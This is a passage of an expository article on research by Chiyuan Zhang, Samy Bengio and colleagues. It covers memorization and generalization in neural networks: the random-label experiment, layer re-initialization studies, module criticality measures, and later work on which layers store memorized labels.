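# Studies by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues on memorization and the roles of layers in neural networks

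## The puzzle: networks that can memorize and still generalize

Deep neural networks are computer models that often have many more adjustable values than examples to learn from. Such a model could memorize its examples and do no better than guessing on new data. Yet large networks tend to do well on new data, and researchers still disagree about why. In February 2019, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues, most of them at Google, posted two experimental studies on this question. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) undid the training of single layers in trained networks. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks on one image and tested them on others. Both studies build on an earlier experiment by Zhang, Bengio and three other researchers, in which networks learned randomly assigned labels.

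### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple fixed rule to each sum. The multipliers in these sums are the network's weights. The most common rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums and changes negative ones to zero. The results are the input to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer takes pixel values and the last layer produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

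Training starts from random weights. A program runs labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the network's outputs and the right answers. It then works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

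$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. This method is called gradient descent. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Training error is the share of the training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same source that were not used in training.

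An overparameterized network has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Many different settings of those weights fit the data, but only some generalize, meaning that the network also behaves correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. Memorization means fitting training examples in a way that does not carry over to new inputs. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit.

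### The random-label experiment

Chiyuan Zhang, then an intern at Google Brain, sharpened the puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, a 2016 paper written with Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals. They copied a training set and replaced every label in the copy with one drawn at random from the list of classes, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". Each picture kept its random label throughout training, so a network could in principle learn the pairing, even though nothing in the picture indicated the label. The researchers then trained the same architectures with the same settings on the true and the random labels.

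They used two standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet has 1,281,167 in 1,000 classes. The figures below come from runs without explicit regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. "Fully connected" means that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Inception and Alexnet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image.

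| Data and network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| CIFAR-10, small Alexnet | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
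| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels necessarily did no better than guessing on test data, but they surprisingly reached zero training error. The team had not retuned anything for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Networks also reached zero training error when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. When they randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks were evidently learning from the remaining signal while memorizing the noise.

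Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. For any $n$ distinct examples of $d$ numbers each, a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any desired outputs. The construction projects the examples onto a line so that no two land on the same point, then places one unit's threshold just below each point. Each unit outputs zero for all examples to the left of its threshold, so the output weights can be solved for one at a time, from left to right. For CIFAR-10 at the cropped size the team used, the formula gives about 102,000 weights, compared with 1,649,402 in the small Inception network.

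These results undercut a whole family of explanations. Classical learning theory bounds test error by training error plus a term for capacity, the range of functions that a model could represent. One common measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is close to a formal version of the experiment:

$$\text{complexity of } \mathcal H = \text{average over } s \text{ of } \max_{h\in\mathcal H}\; \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

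Each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the formula measures how closely the best function $h$ in the family $\mathcal H$ can match these random signs on the inputs $x_i$. A family that matches them perfectly scores about 1, the maximum, and the bound then allows any test error. The small Inception network had the same capacity in both runs, but its test error was about 14% in one and 90% in the other, so a number that depends only on the architecture cannot explain the difference. The classical bounds are still true, but they are too loose to explain these results.

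Explicit regularization did not explain the generalization either. The small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set with random cropping and a weight penalty, and 85.75% without them. On ImageNet, regularization had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, but a network that scores 59.80% on a thousand classes is still generalizing. Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random labels even with two regularizers switched on. The experiment showed that networks can memorize, but it could not show whether they do so when the labels are true.

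### Rival explanations

Since capacity did not separate good solutions from bad ones, researchers turned to how training selects among them, a shift that *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) traces to the random-label result. One possible answer is that gradient descent favours simple solutions, which can be proved for a linear model. If the weights start at zero, every step adds a multiple of some training example, so the final weights are a combination of the examples. Only one such combination fits the labels exactly, and it is the solution with the smallest norm, roughly the smallest overall size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that a method of this kind, without regularization, misread only 1.2% of test digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. But a preprocessing step that halved the error raised the norm from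 about 220 to 390, so a small norm is a poor guide to which solution generalizes. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang and colleagues called the broader idea that gradient descent favours simple solutions a "cult belief" among researchers.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied the order in which networks learn. They trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starts. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly every time and others incorrectly every time, which suggests that some examples follow patterns it finds early. With noise, examples differed much less in how often the network classified them correctly. When some training labels were random, accuracy on clean held-out data peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then declined as it fitted the noise. The researchers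 concluded that networks learn simple patterns before memorizing, and that the data matter as much as the architecture. They acknowledged that this does not explain why the patterns learned early generalize.

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, proved that some prediction rules can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still come close to the best possible error. In high dimensions, these rules can confine the effect of a wrong label to a tiny neighbourhood of the mislabelled example. For example, suppose the corners of a region of $d$-dimensional space are $d+1$ training examples, one of them mislabelled. A rule that copies the nearest example gets about $1/d$ of the region wrong, while a rule that blends the corners smoothly gets about $1/2^d$ wrong, which is negligible when $d$ is large. The proofs cover rules that predict from nearby examples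 and don't establish whether trained networks behave the same way.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, went further and argued that memorization can be necessary. Real data have a long tail: many kinds of example, such as an unusual bird seen from an unusual angle, turn up only once in a training set of $n$ examples. Some of these kinds are common enough, with a frequency around $1/n$, that they will probably turn up in testing too. Others are freaks. From a single sighting a learner cannot tell which is which, so it does best to memorize the labels of both. In the simplest version of his model,

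$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of one-off examples misfitted}$$

where $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a kind of example given that it appeared exactly once. For a standard long-tailed distribution over 50,000 kinds, with 50,000 training examples, Feldman estimated that a learner that does not fit its one-off examples loses about 7 percentage points, where the best possible error is about 15%. The argument depends on the shape of the data, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), judges it unclear how far such results carry over to more typical datasets.

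These answers are compatible. Simplicity and learning order concern which solution training reaches, while Belkin's and Feldman's results concern what exact fitting costs or gains. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that older theory already covers most of the ground. He starts from a bound that leaves the number of available functions out of account. For the function $h$ that training found, and with a chance of failure no greater than $\delta$,

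$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\big(\delta\,P(h)\big)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\Delta$ the range of the error measure and $P(h)$ a weight fixed in advance, larger for simpler functions. A huge network can score well on this bound if the function it ends up with compresses into a small file. Wilson describes the underlying principle as a soft inductive bias: allow every solution, but prefer the simple ones. He reproduces the pattern of the noisy-label results with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, and so denies that it is peculiar to neural networks.

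The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out that compression bounds like this one still favour models with fewer parameters, although larger models generalize better in practice. Certifying a compressible network after training also doesn't explain why training produced it. In October 2026, *Memorization in image classification* still described generalization as a central puzzle. Its experiments found that networks which had memorized the same random labels gave substantially different answers on unseen inputs, so perfect agreement on the training set does little to determine what a network does on other inputs. There is much less dispute now that a network can memorize some of its examples and generalize broadly at the same time.

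### Three measures of memorization

Researchers disagree partly because they measure memorization in at least three ways. The random-label experiment measures it by training accuracy on labels that are wrong or have no relation to the inputs. This tests how well an architecture and training method can memorize, but it cannot identify which examples a network has memorized in an ordinary dataset with true labels.

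For that, Feldman defined a leave-one-out score. Let $p_{\text{with}}$ be the probability that a network trained on the whole training set gives a certain example the label it carries there, and $p_{\text{without}}$ the same probability for a network trained on everything except that example. Then

$$\text{memorization score} = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. If networks trained with a picture label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time, the score is 0.75. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5. A correctly labelled, typical picture scores near zero however well the network fits it, because networks can learn its label from similar pictures in the dataset. The score's average over examples and possible datasets equals the expected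 gap between training and test accuracy.

*Identity Crisis* measures memorization differently, in networks trained to reproduce an input image. After training on one image, a network may learn the identity function, which returns any input unchanged, or a constant function, which returns the training image whatever the input. Both functions fit the training image perfectly, so training error can't distinguish them, but their outputs on other inputs can. Zhang and colleagues count collapse to the constant function as memorization and measure it by the correlation between the network's output and the training image.

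### The two papers of 2019

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer examine which layers' learned weights a trained network depends on. They presented the work at a workshop on deep-learning phenomena at ICML 2019 and published the journal version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022. In their main test, they reset one layer to its random starting weights, without retraining, and measured how much the network's performance dropped. For many layers of large networks, the drop was small. If a network barely uses what some layers learned, counting all its weights overstates the complexity of the function it has learned.

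Moritz Hardt and Michael C. Mozer joined the same three authors for *Identity Crisis*, published at ICLR 2020. The paper examines which function a network learns when its training data leave the choice almost entirely open. It uses a deliberately artificial setting, with one training example and a known target, because this makes the network's inductive bias easier to see. The learned function varied sharply with architecture and depth.

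Samy Bengio later moved to Apple, where he co-wrote two papers on whether language models reason or match patterns. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) found that the models' accuracy on school arithmetic fell when the researchers changed the numbers or added an irrelevant clause. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles passed a certain size. Alex Lawsen replied in June 2025 that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that limits on answer length explained other failures. Both papers describe the models of their day, and newer models solve far harder mathematical problems.

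## Resetting the layers of a trained network

The random-label experiment did not show how much of its capacity a network uses when the labels are true. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang and colleagues studied this question one layer at a time. The figures below come from the May 2019 version of the paper.

### The two tests

A network with $D$ layers has weights $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_D)$, where $\theta_d$ holds all the weights of layer $d$. Training starts from random weights $\theta_d^0$, drawn from a distribution that depends on the layer's type and size, and ends after $T$ steps at $\theta_d^T$. The researchers saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Checkpoint 0 holds the random starting weights.

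Re-initialization, or resetting, puts one layer back to its own starting weights and keeps the trained weights of all the others:

$$(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_{d-1}^T,\; \theta_d^0,\; \theta_{d+1}^T, \dots, \theta_D^T)$$

Re-randomization also keeps the trained weights of the other layers, but gives layer $d$ a new random draw from the same distribution instead of $\theta_d^0$.

In both cases, the layer's weights are random and contain nothing learned from the data. But $\theta_d^0$ was in place when the other layers started training, whereas the newly drawn weights played no part in training. The researchers also rewound layers to later checkpoints to see when in training a layer's weights became good enough. They never retrained the network after any of these changes, so the test error they report is for a network that combines reset and trained weights.

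Zhang and colleagues call a layer robust if resetting it reduces the network's performance negligibly or not at all, and critical otherwise. They set no numerical threshold. The abstract of the 2022 journal version says that layers fall into these classes "morally", which is mathematicians' slang for "in spirit". In the same abstract, they also softened their 2019 claim that resetting a robust layer had "no negative consequence", saying instead that it caused no "adverse decline in performance". The later wording fits the results better, since some of the resets visibly reduced performance.

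### Fully connected networks

The simplest case was a fully connected network (FCN) with three layers of 256 units and a final layer that gives one score per class, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Re-randomizing any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer also did severe damage, but resetting any other layer did little harm. An FCN with five such layers behaved the same way. The researchers also measured the test loss of this larger network, since loss can rise even when predictions stay the same, and it followed the same pattern as the test error.

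The upper layers work nearly as well with their initial weights as with their trained ones, but they fail with new random weights drawn the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the upper layers of a network with spare capacity act as random projections, which are fixed, arbitrary mixtures of their inputs. If so, the first layer learns features that suit one particular set of mixtures, and new random weights produce different mixtures that those features don't suit.

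To test the effect of width, the team trained FCNs with hidden layers of different sizes, five times each from different random starts, and averaged the drop in performance from resetting each layer above the first. On MNIST, the drop shrank as the layers grew wider. Narrow networks relied on every layer, while wide ones depended mostly on the first. The trend was less clear on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of classes and about as many training images as MNIST, but whose photographs are harder to classify. The researchers concluded that deep networks automatically adjust their effective complexity to the task, with only a few critical layers when a big network learns something easy. They cautioned that robustness on two different tasks is hard to compare directly, so the evidence on width is firmer than the evidence on difficulty.

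### Convolutional and residual networks

VGG networks, a family of plain convolutional networks (CNNs), had many more critical layers than the FCNs. The pattern was similar, though, with critical layers near the input and robust layers near the output.

Residual networks (ResNets) broke this pattern. A ResNet consists mostly of residual blocks, groups of layers whose output is added to their input, and the study treats each block as one layer. If $x$ is the input to a block and $g$ the function that its layers compute, the block's output is

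$$x + g(x;\, \theta_d)$$

A skip connection carries the term $x$ past the block's layers. The standard designs arrange these blocks in four stages. From one stage to the next, the image shrinks and the number of channels, or filter outputs, doubles, so the skip connection in a stage's first block often has to convert the input to the new shape before it is added to the output.

The critical blocks were spread across the network instead of clustering near the input. Within each stage, though, the sensitive part was at the bottom, as in a small VGG or FCN. Capacity also mattered. On ImageNet, which is much harder than CIFAR-10, many ordinary blocks of the relatively small ResNet-18 became critical, while the corresponding blocks of bigger ResNets stayed robust.

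The robust residual blocks also tolerated re-randomization, whereas re-randomizing any layer of the FCN had ruined its performance. The final classifier of the same ResNets, which has no skip connection, tolerated resetting but not re-randomization. Zhang and colleagues suggest the dominance of the skip connection as a possible reason. If $x$ is large compared with $g(x;\theta_d)$, then replacing $\theta_d$ with random weights of ordinary size changes the sum only slightly, so the next block's input stays nearly the same. A plain layer has no such bypass, so new weights replace its whole output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) had earlier found that they could delete or reorder some blocks of a trained ResNet without much loss, which supports this explanation.

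They also used this robustness against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image calculated to make a network misclassify it. They prepared four sets of random weights for each block of a trained ResNet. Each time the network classified an image, they picked some stages at random and replaced the weights of one block in each with one of that block's random sets. In a network with two stages of four blocks, replacing a block in both stages lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91.05% to 87.70%. Accuracy under a simple one-step attack rose from 12.75% to 71.18%, but under a stronger attack that takes many steps, only from 0.33% to 9.65%. The researchers did not consider this a good defence, and expected that an attack designed for randomized networks would probably break it.

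### Distance moved during training

Zhang and colleagues doubted that robust layers are simply those that training hardly changed. Gradients can grow as they are calculated backwards from the output to the input, in which case the first layer would receive the largest updates and lose the most when reset. But if this were the explanation, they would have expected sensitivity to decline gradually from layer to layer, and in the FCN it dropped abruptly after the first.

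To check, they measured how far each layer had moved from its starting weights. One measure was a root-mean-square distance over the layer's $m$ weights, written here as $\theta_{d,i}$ for the $i$-th weight of layer $d$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\theta_{d,i}^T - \theta_{d,i}^0\right)^2}$$

The other was the largest change in any single weight. In the FCNs on MNIST, neither had any obvious relation to robustness.

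The larger networks gave mixed results. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the critical lower layers had moved further by the root-mean-square measure. By the other measure, some upper layers had also moved a long way but were still robust. In ResNet-50, the sensitive blocks had moved slightly further than the rest, and the correlation was weak. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) reports that a third measure, the operator norm (the largest factor by which a change in the weights can stretch any input), also fails to separate critical from non-critical parts.

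Both versions of the paper say that robust layers barely change in many cases. Even if that is true, a layer's robustness depends on whether the rest of the network relies on the change, and evidently not on how small the change is.

### Weight decay and batch normalization

Most of the experiments left out two techniques that were standard at the time, weight decay and batch normalization. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network so that they have a common average and spread across a batch of examples. Zhang and colleagues omitted both to minimize anything that changes weights or internal signals for reasons other than the task. Without these techniques, error rates rose by 3 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 10 on ImageNet.

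When the researchers trained VGG16 with batch normalization, it no longer had any robust layers. So, at least in VGG networks, whether a layer is critical or robust depends on the training method as well as the architecture and task.

ResNet-50 still showed differences between layers when trained with both techniques. Rewinding a layer to checkpoint 1, saved early in training, could do more harm than resetting it to its starting weights at checkpoint 0, even though the layer had learned something by checkpoint 1. On CIFAR-10, a few layers had moved very far from their starting weights by checkpoint 1, which may explain the greater harm. If some weights move far from their starting values early in training and later return, their values at checkpoint 1 would fit the trained network worse than their starting values do.

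### Resetting many layers, freezing them and removing them

For the three deepest ResNets, the researchers compared resetting one block at a time with two treatments of a whole group of blocks, which included every residual block except the first of each stage. In one treatment, they froze the group at its random starting weights and trained only the rest of the network. In the other, they removed the group before training. The table gives test error in per cent. For single resets, it gives the average over the blocks in the group, followed by the standard deviation.

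| Data and network | Fully trained | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
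| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Resetting a single block lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by an average of only 0.20 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, the average drops were 1.37 and 3.80 points, so accuracy fell more in the shallower network and on the harder task. The spread of the ResNet-50 drops on ImageNet is larger than their average, which suggests that resetting a few blocks caused most of the loss and resetting the others caused very little. These averages leave out the first block of each stage, where the sensitive layers tended to be.

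A network may withstand the resetting of any one of its robust blocks but lack joint robustness, the ability to withstand the resetting of several layers together. When the researchers reset all the robust blocks of a trained network at once, ResNet-18 held up fairly well on CIFAR-10, but the deeper ResNets did not. The five-layer FCN also failed on MNIST when they reset every layer above the first, although each of those layers was robust individually. Small disturbances may add up, and a deeper network has many more of them because more blocks are reset. In the standard designs, there are four of these blocks in ResNet-18 and 46 in ResNet-152.

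Other groupings worked better. In the FCN, resetting two of every three layers did somewhat less harm, and when every other layer was reset, about half of the layers were jointly robust. Resetting every other block also helped in the ResNets. The trained layers between the reset ones may correct some of the disturbance before it builds up, though the experiments did not isolate the cause. The researchers did not try every grouping, so more than half of the layers may be jointly robust.

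Freezing the blocks from the start did far less damage than resetting them together after training, because the remaining layers could adapt to the random weights. ResNet-152 lost only 0.63 points on CIFAR-10 and about 4 on ImageNet with 46 of its 50 blocks frozen. The network can therefore learn to do without trained weights in those blocks, but ordinary training does not produce a network that still works when they are all reset.

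Removing the blocks gives the same result in all three rows for each dataset, because the three designs differ only in how many blocks each stage contains and become the same network once each stage has one block left. On CIFAR-10, this small network came within a point of the full ones, so the task hardly needed the other blocks. On ImageNet, it did much worse than the frozen versions of ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which Zhang and colleagues took to mean that frozen random layers can still help by supplying random projections of their input. But random layers evidently helped only in the deeper networks, since the frozen ResNet-50 had an error of 44.36%, nearly 3 points worse than with the blocks removed.

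### From robust layers to a bound on test error

For a network with $m$ weights and $n$ training examples, the classical bounds that count parameters have the form

$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + B(m, n)$$

where $B$ grows with the number of weights and shrinks with the number of examples. Now suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the weights can go back to their starting values, and that this raises training error by at most $\varepsilon$. Those starting values were drawn before the network saw any data, so they cannot have memorized any of it. Only the other $(1-\rho)m$ weights count, and for the reset network the bound becomes

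$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \varepsilon + B\big((1-\rho)m,\, n\big)$$

The training error on the right-hand side is still that of the original network. If $\rho$ is large and $\varepsilon$ is small, the reset network has a better guarantee than one based on counting all its weights. This would help explain how a network with more capacity than it needs can generalize, because much of that capacity goes unused.

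The argument depends on all the reset layers being robust together, and the experiments support that for at most about half of the layers. Half the layers can also contain much less than half the weights. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the first layer of the five-layer FCN contains about 201,000 of the network's 467,000 weights, and that layer is critical. Resetting alternate layers above it would free less than 30% of the weights.

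About 330,000 weights ($m$) would then remain, for 60,000 training images ($n$). Bounds that count parameters grow at least roughly as $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is more than 2 here. Since an error rate can never exceed 1, such a bound is true but uninformative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that parameter counting is usually uninformative for deep networks, and presented the calculation as the easiest way to see the benefit of robust layers. They added that most of the newer bounds proposed for deep networks were even looser at the time, and expected that information about individual layers could tighten some of those as well.

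The calculation also assumes that the set of reset layers was fixed before anyone saw the data, but the researchers identified the robust layers by testing a trained network. One remedy is to make the bound hold for every possible set at once. A network with $D$ layers has $2^D$ such sets, so this adds a term of about $D \ln 2$ to the complexity, or roughly 35 for 50 layers. This is small compared with hundreds of thousands of weights, so the problem is much less serious than the looseness of the bound.

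The guarantee is also limited to the reset network and does not cover the one that training produced. Bounds based on compressing a trained network have the same limitation. Good performance after a reset makes it plausible that the original network is simple too, but the inequality does not prove it.

The experiments more directly support a criticism of existing measures. Counting weights does not distinguish robust layers from critical ones, and the distances that the researchers measured do not do so reliably. Zhang and colleagues extend the criticism to flatness, the idea that networks generalize well when small changes to their weights barely affect the loss. Resetting differs from such small changes because it can move a layer a long way, but only back to values it had earlier in training. Even so, the layers responded so differently that the researchers recommend analysing flatness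 layer by layer, taking the architecture into account, because a single figure for the whole network would hide the differences.

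## Later tests of which layers matter and where memorized examples are stored

Zhang and colleagues had labeled layers as either robust or critical. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Niladri Chatterji, Behnam Neyshabur and Hanie Sedghi instead gave each module a number for how critical it is, and used these numbers to compare whole architectures.

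### A measure of criticality

Chatterji and colleagues reset each module separately, where a module is a single convolutional or fully connected layer. Zhang and colleagues had reset each residual block as a whole. In ResNet-18, most modules could still go back to their starting weights with little effect on training error, but one convolution in the second stage was critical. Results were similar with a different optimizer and a different way of drawing the starting weights.

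A reset is all or nothing. The new measure also covers the points in between, on the straight line from a module's starting weights to its trained ones:

$$\theta_d(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_d^0 + \alpha\,\theta_d^T$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the module has its trained weights, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is fully reset. The researchers then add random noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the weights and check the training error. The module's criticality is

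$$\mu_d = \min_{0\le\alpha,\sigma\le1} \frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert\theta_d^T-\theta_d^0\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} \quad\text{such that the average training error with weights } \theta_d(\alpha)+u \text{ is at most } \varepsilon$$

The numerator is the squared distance remaining between the module's weights and their starting values. A module scores low if its weights can move most of the way back, and then have a lot of noise added, without the error exceeding the limit. Suppose training moved a module a distance of 10. If the error stays within the limit at $\alpha = 0.1$ with noise of 0.1, the score is at most 100. If $\alpha$ cannot go below 0.9 and the noise cannot exceed 0.01, the score is at least 810,000. In the experiments, the limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.1.

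The criticality of a network is the sum over its modules. Chatterji and colleagues derived the measure from a bound on test error, which for $n$ training examples and a chance of failure $\delta$ has the form

$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac14\,\mu + \ln(n/\delta) + \text{smaller terms}}{n-1}}$$

This bound covers the trained network itself, unlike the weight-counting argument in the original paper. To derive it, the researchers assumed that moving the weights back and adding noise never improves test error, which they conjecture is true in almost any realistic case. The bound also requires a value of $\mu$ for which all the modules move at once, but the experiments tested them one at a time. Since layers that are robust individually can fail when moved together, the measured totals probably understate the total the bound requires. Even so, they are too large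 for a useful guarantee. The lowest total on CIFAR-10, about 170,000 for ResNet-34, already gives a limit slightly above 1 with 50,000 training images.

The measure did better at ranking architectures. The researchers trained nine networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their ranking by total criticality with their ranking by generalization error, here the gap between test and training error. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair, was 0.55 for the new measure, 0.42 for the best rival measure and 0.16 for the number of weights. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it was again 0.55 for the new measure and 0.33 for the best rival. Networks with lower total criticality tended to generalize better. A ResNet-18 trained on true labels also had a lower total than one trained with 20% of the labels randomized.

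A score of 0.55 means the two rankings agreed on 28 of the 36 pairs. Two of the nine networks were FCNs, which had by far the largest totals and generalized worst, so the measure correctly ordered every pair of an FCN and a convolutional network. Among the seven convolutional networks, it ordered 14 of 21 pairs correctly on each dataset, compared with about half for guessing. It ranked VGG11 best on CIFAR-100, although only the two FCNs generalized worse.

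### Fifty networks that differ only in their training

In the original study, adding batch normalization left VGG16 with no robust layers. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training much more broadly in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* They collected fifty ResNet-50 models that had been trained on the same ImageNet data but with different methods. Some developers had altered the training images in various ways, while others had used adversarial attacks during training, self-supervised methods that learn from images without labels, or newer combinations of settings.

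For each model, the team replaced one layer's weights with new random draws, which makes this a test of re-randomization. They measured criticality by comparing the model's output probabilities before the change, $p$, with those after it, $q$:

$$\text{criticality} = \text{average over images of } \left(1 - \frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}\right)$$

The result is 0% if the probabilities stay the same and 100% if they no longer overlap. The team used 10,000 validation images and averaged over three random draws.

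No layer was robust in all fifty models. One convolution in the third stage averaged 36% criticality but reached 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which blends training photographs with other images such as fractals. Three of the four self-supervised methods the team discusses left many robust layers in the last three stages, while the fourth, SimCLRv2, left none there. Adversarial training raised average criticality in proportion to the strength of the attacks, mainly in the first two stages.

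The layers that were critical in every model included the first convolution, the final classifier and most of the convolutions at the start of a stage. This agrees with the original ResNet results for the start of each stage and the final classifier.

The other results don't clearly contradict each other either, because the two studies measured different things. A network's probabilities can change while its answer stays the same. If they go from 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, criticality is 14% but accuracy is unaffected. Gavrikov and colleagues also changed single layers where Zhang and colleagues had changed whole residual blocks, and giving a layer new random weights is a harsher test than restoring its own starting weights. Still, the fifty models show that architecture and data alone don't determine which layers are critical.

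Across all fifty models, those with higher average criticality tended to have lower ImageNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Without the adversarially trained models, the correlation shrank to −0.17. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so it could account for most of the correlation, and Gavrikov and colleagues consider a causal link unlikely. The 2020 paper by Chatterji and colleagues associates lower total criticality with better generalization, but Gavrikov and colleagues describe it as showing the reverse, that more complex networks generalize better.

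### The dispute over late layers

Other researchers used rewinding to look for memorized examples. Two studies from 2021 placed them in the last layers.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers a network needs to reach its final answer. After each layer, they classified an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar activations (the layer's output values). An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. It was small for typical images and large for confusing or mislabelled ones. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomized, the votes placed mislabelled images in their true class in the earlier layers and matched the false labels only in the later layers. Baldock and colleagues linked this to the view, which they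 credit to an earlier study, that "early layers generalize while later layers memorize".

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels (half in the main examples). They treated the activations for each class as a cloud of points and measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the clouds at each layer. When a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 performed best on test images, it still grouped mislabelled images by their true class. By the end of training, the final layers had regrouped them by their false labels, while the early layers had hardly changed.

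Stephenson and colleagues also took the fully trained network and rewound one layer at a time to earlier checkpoints. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its peak during training, even though the three fully connected layers above it kept their final weights. The team's explanation for the pattern is that correctly labelled images of a class share features, so their gradients add up from the start, while the gradients of randomly labelled images largely cancel out. Weak gradients in the early layers were not the cause, since those gradients stayed large until well after the network had memorized the labels.

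Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) disputed the conclusion in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* Mozer and another member of the team, Chiyuan Zhang, had also worked on *Identity Crisis*. The team gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label, so that a network could reproduce those labels only by memorizing them. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and trained two sizes of ResNet and a small vision transformer.

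First, they compared the gradients from clean and mislabelled images. The mislabelled images, a tenth of the total, contributed about as much to the gradients as all the clean images together, and the two groups pushed the weights in nearly opposite directions. This was true throughout the network, and the last layer did not stand out.

They then rewound single layers and measured how often the networks still gave mislabelled training images their false labels. During training, the networks had given fewer than 20% of these images their false labels until about epoch 30 of 50. Rewinding the last layers to an earlier epoch had little effect, though it should have erased the false labels if those layers stored them. The layers that did matter were at different depths in the three architectures, and were largely the same ones that mattered for clean images.

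In one test, the team reset one layer of a ResNet-9 to checkpoint 0, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave the false labels for nearly 100% of the mislabelled images. The retraining didn't include those false labels, so the other layers must have held the information.

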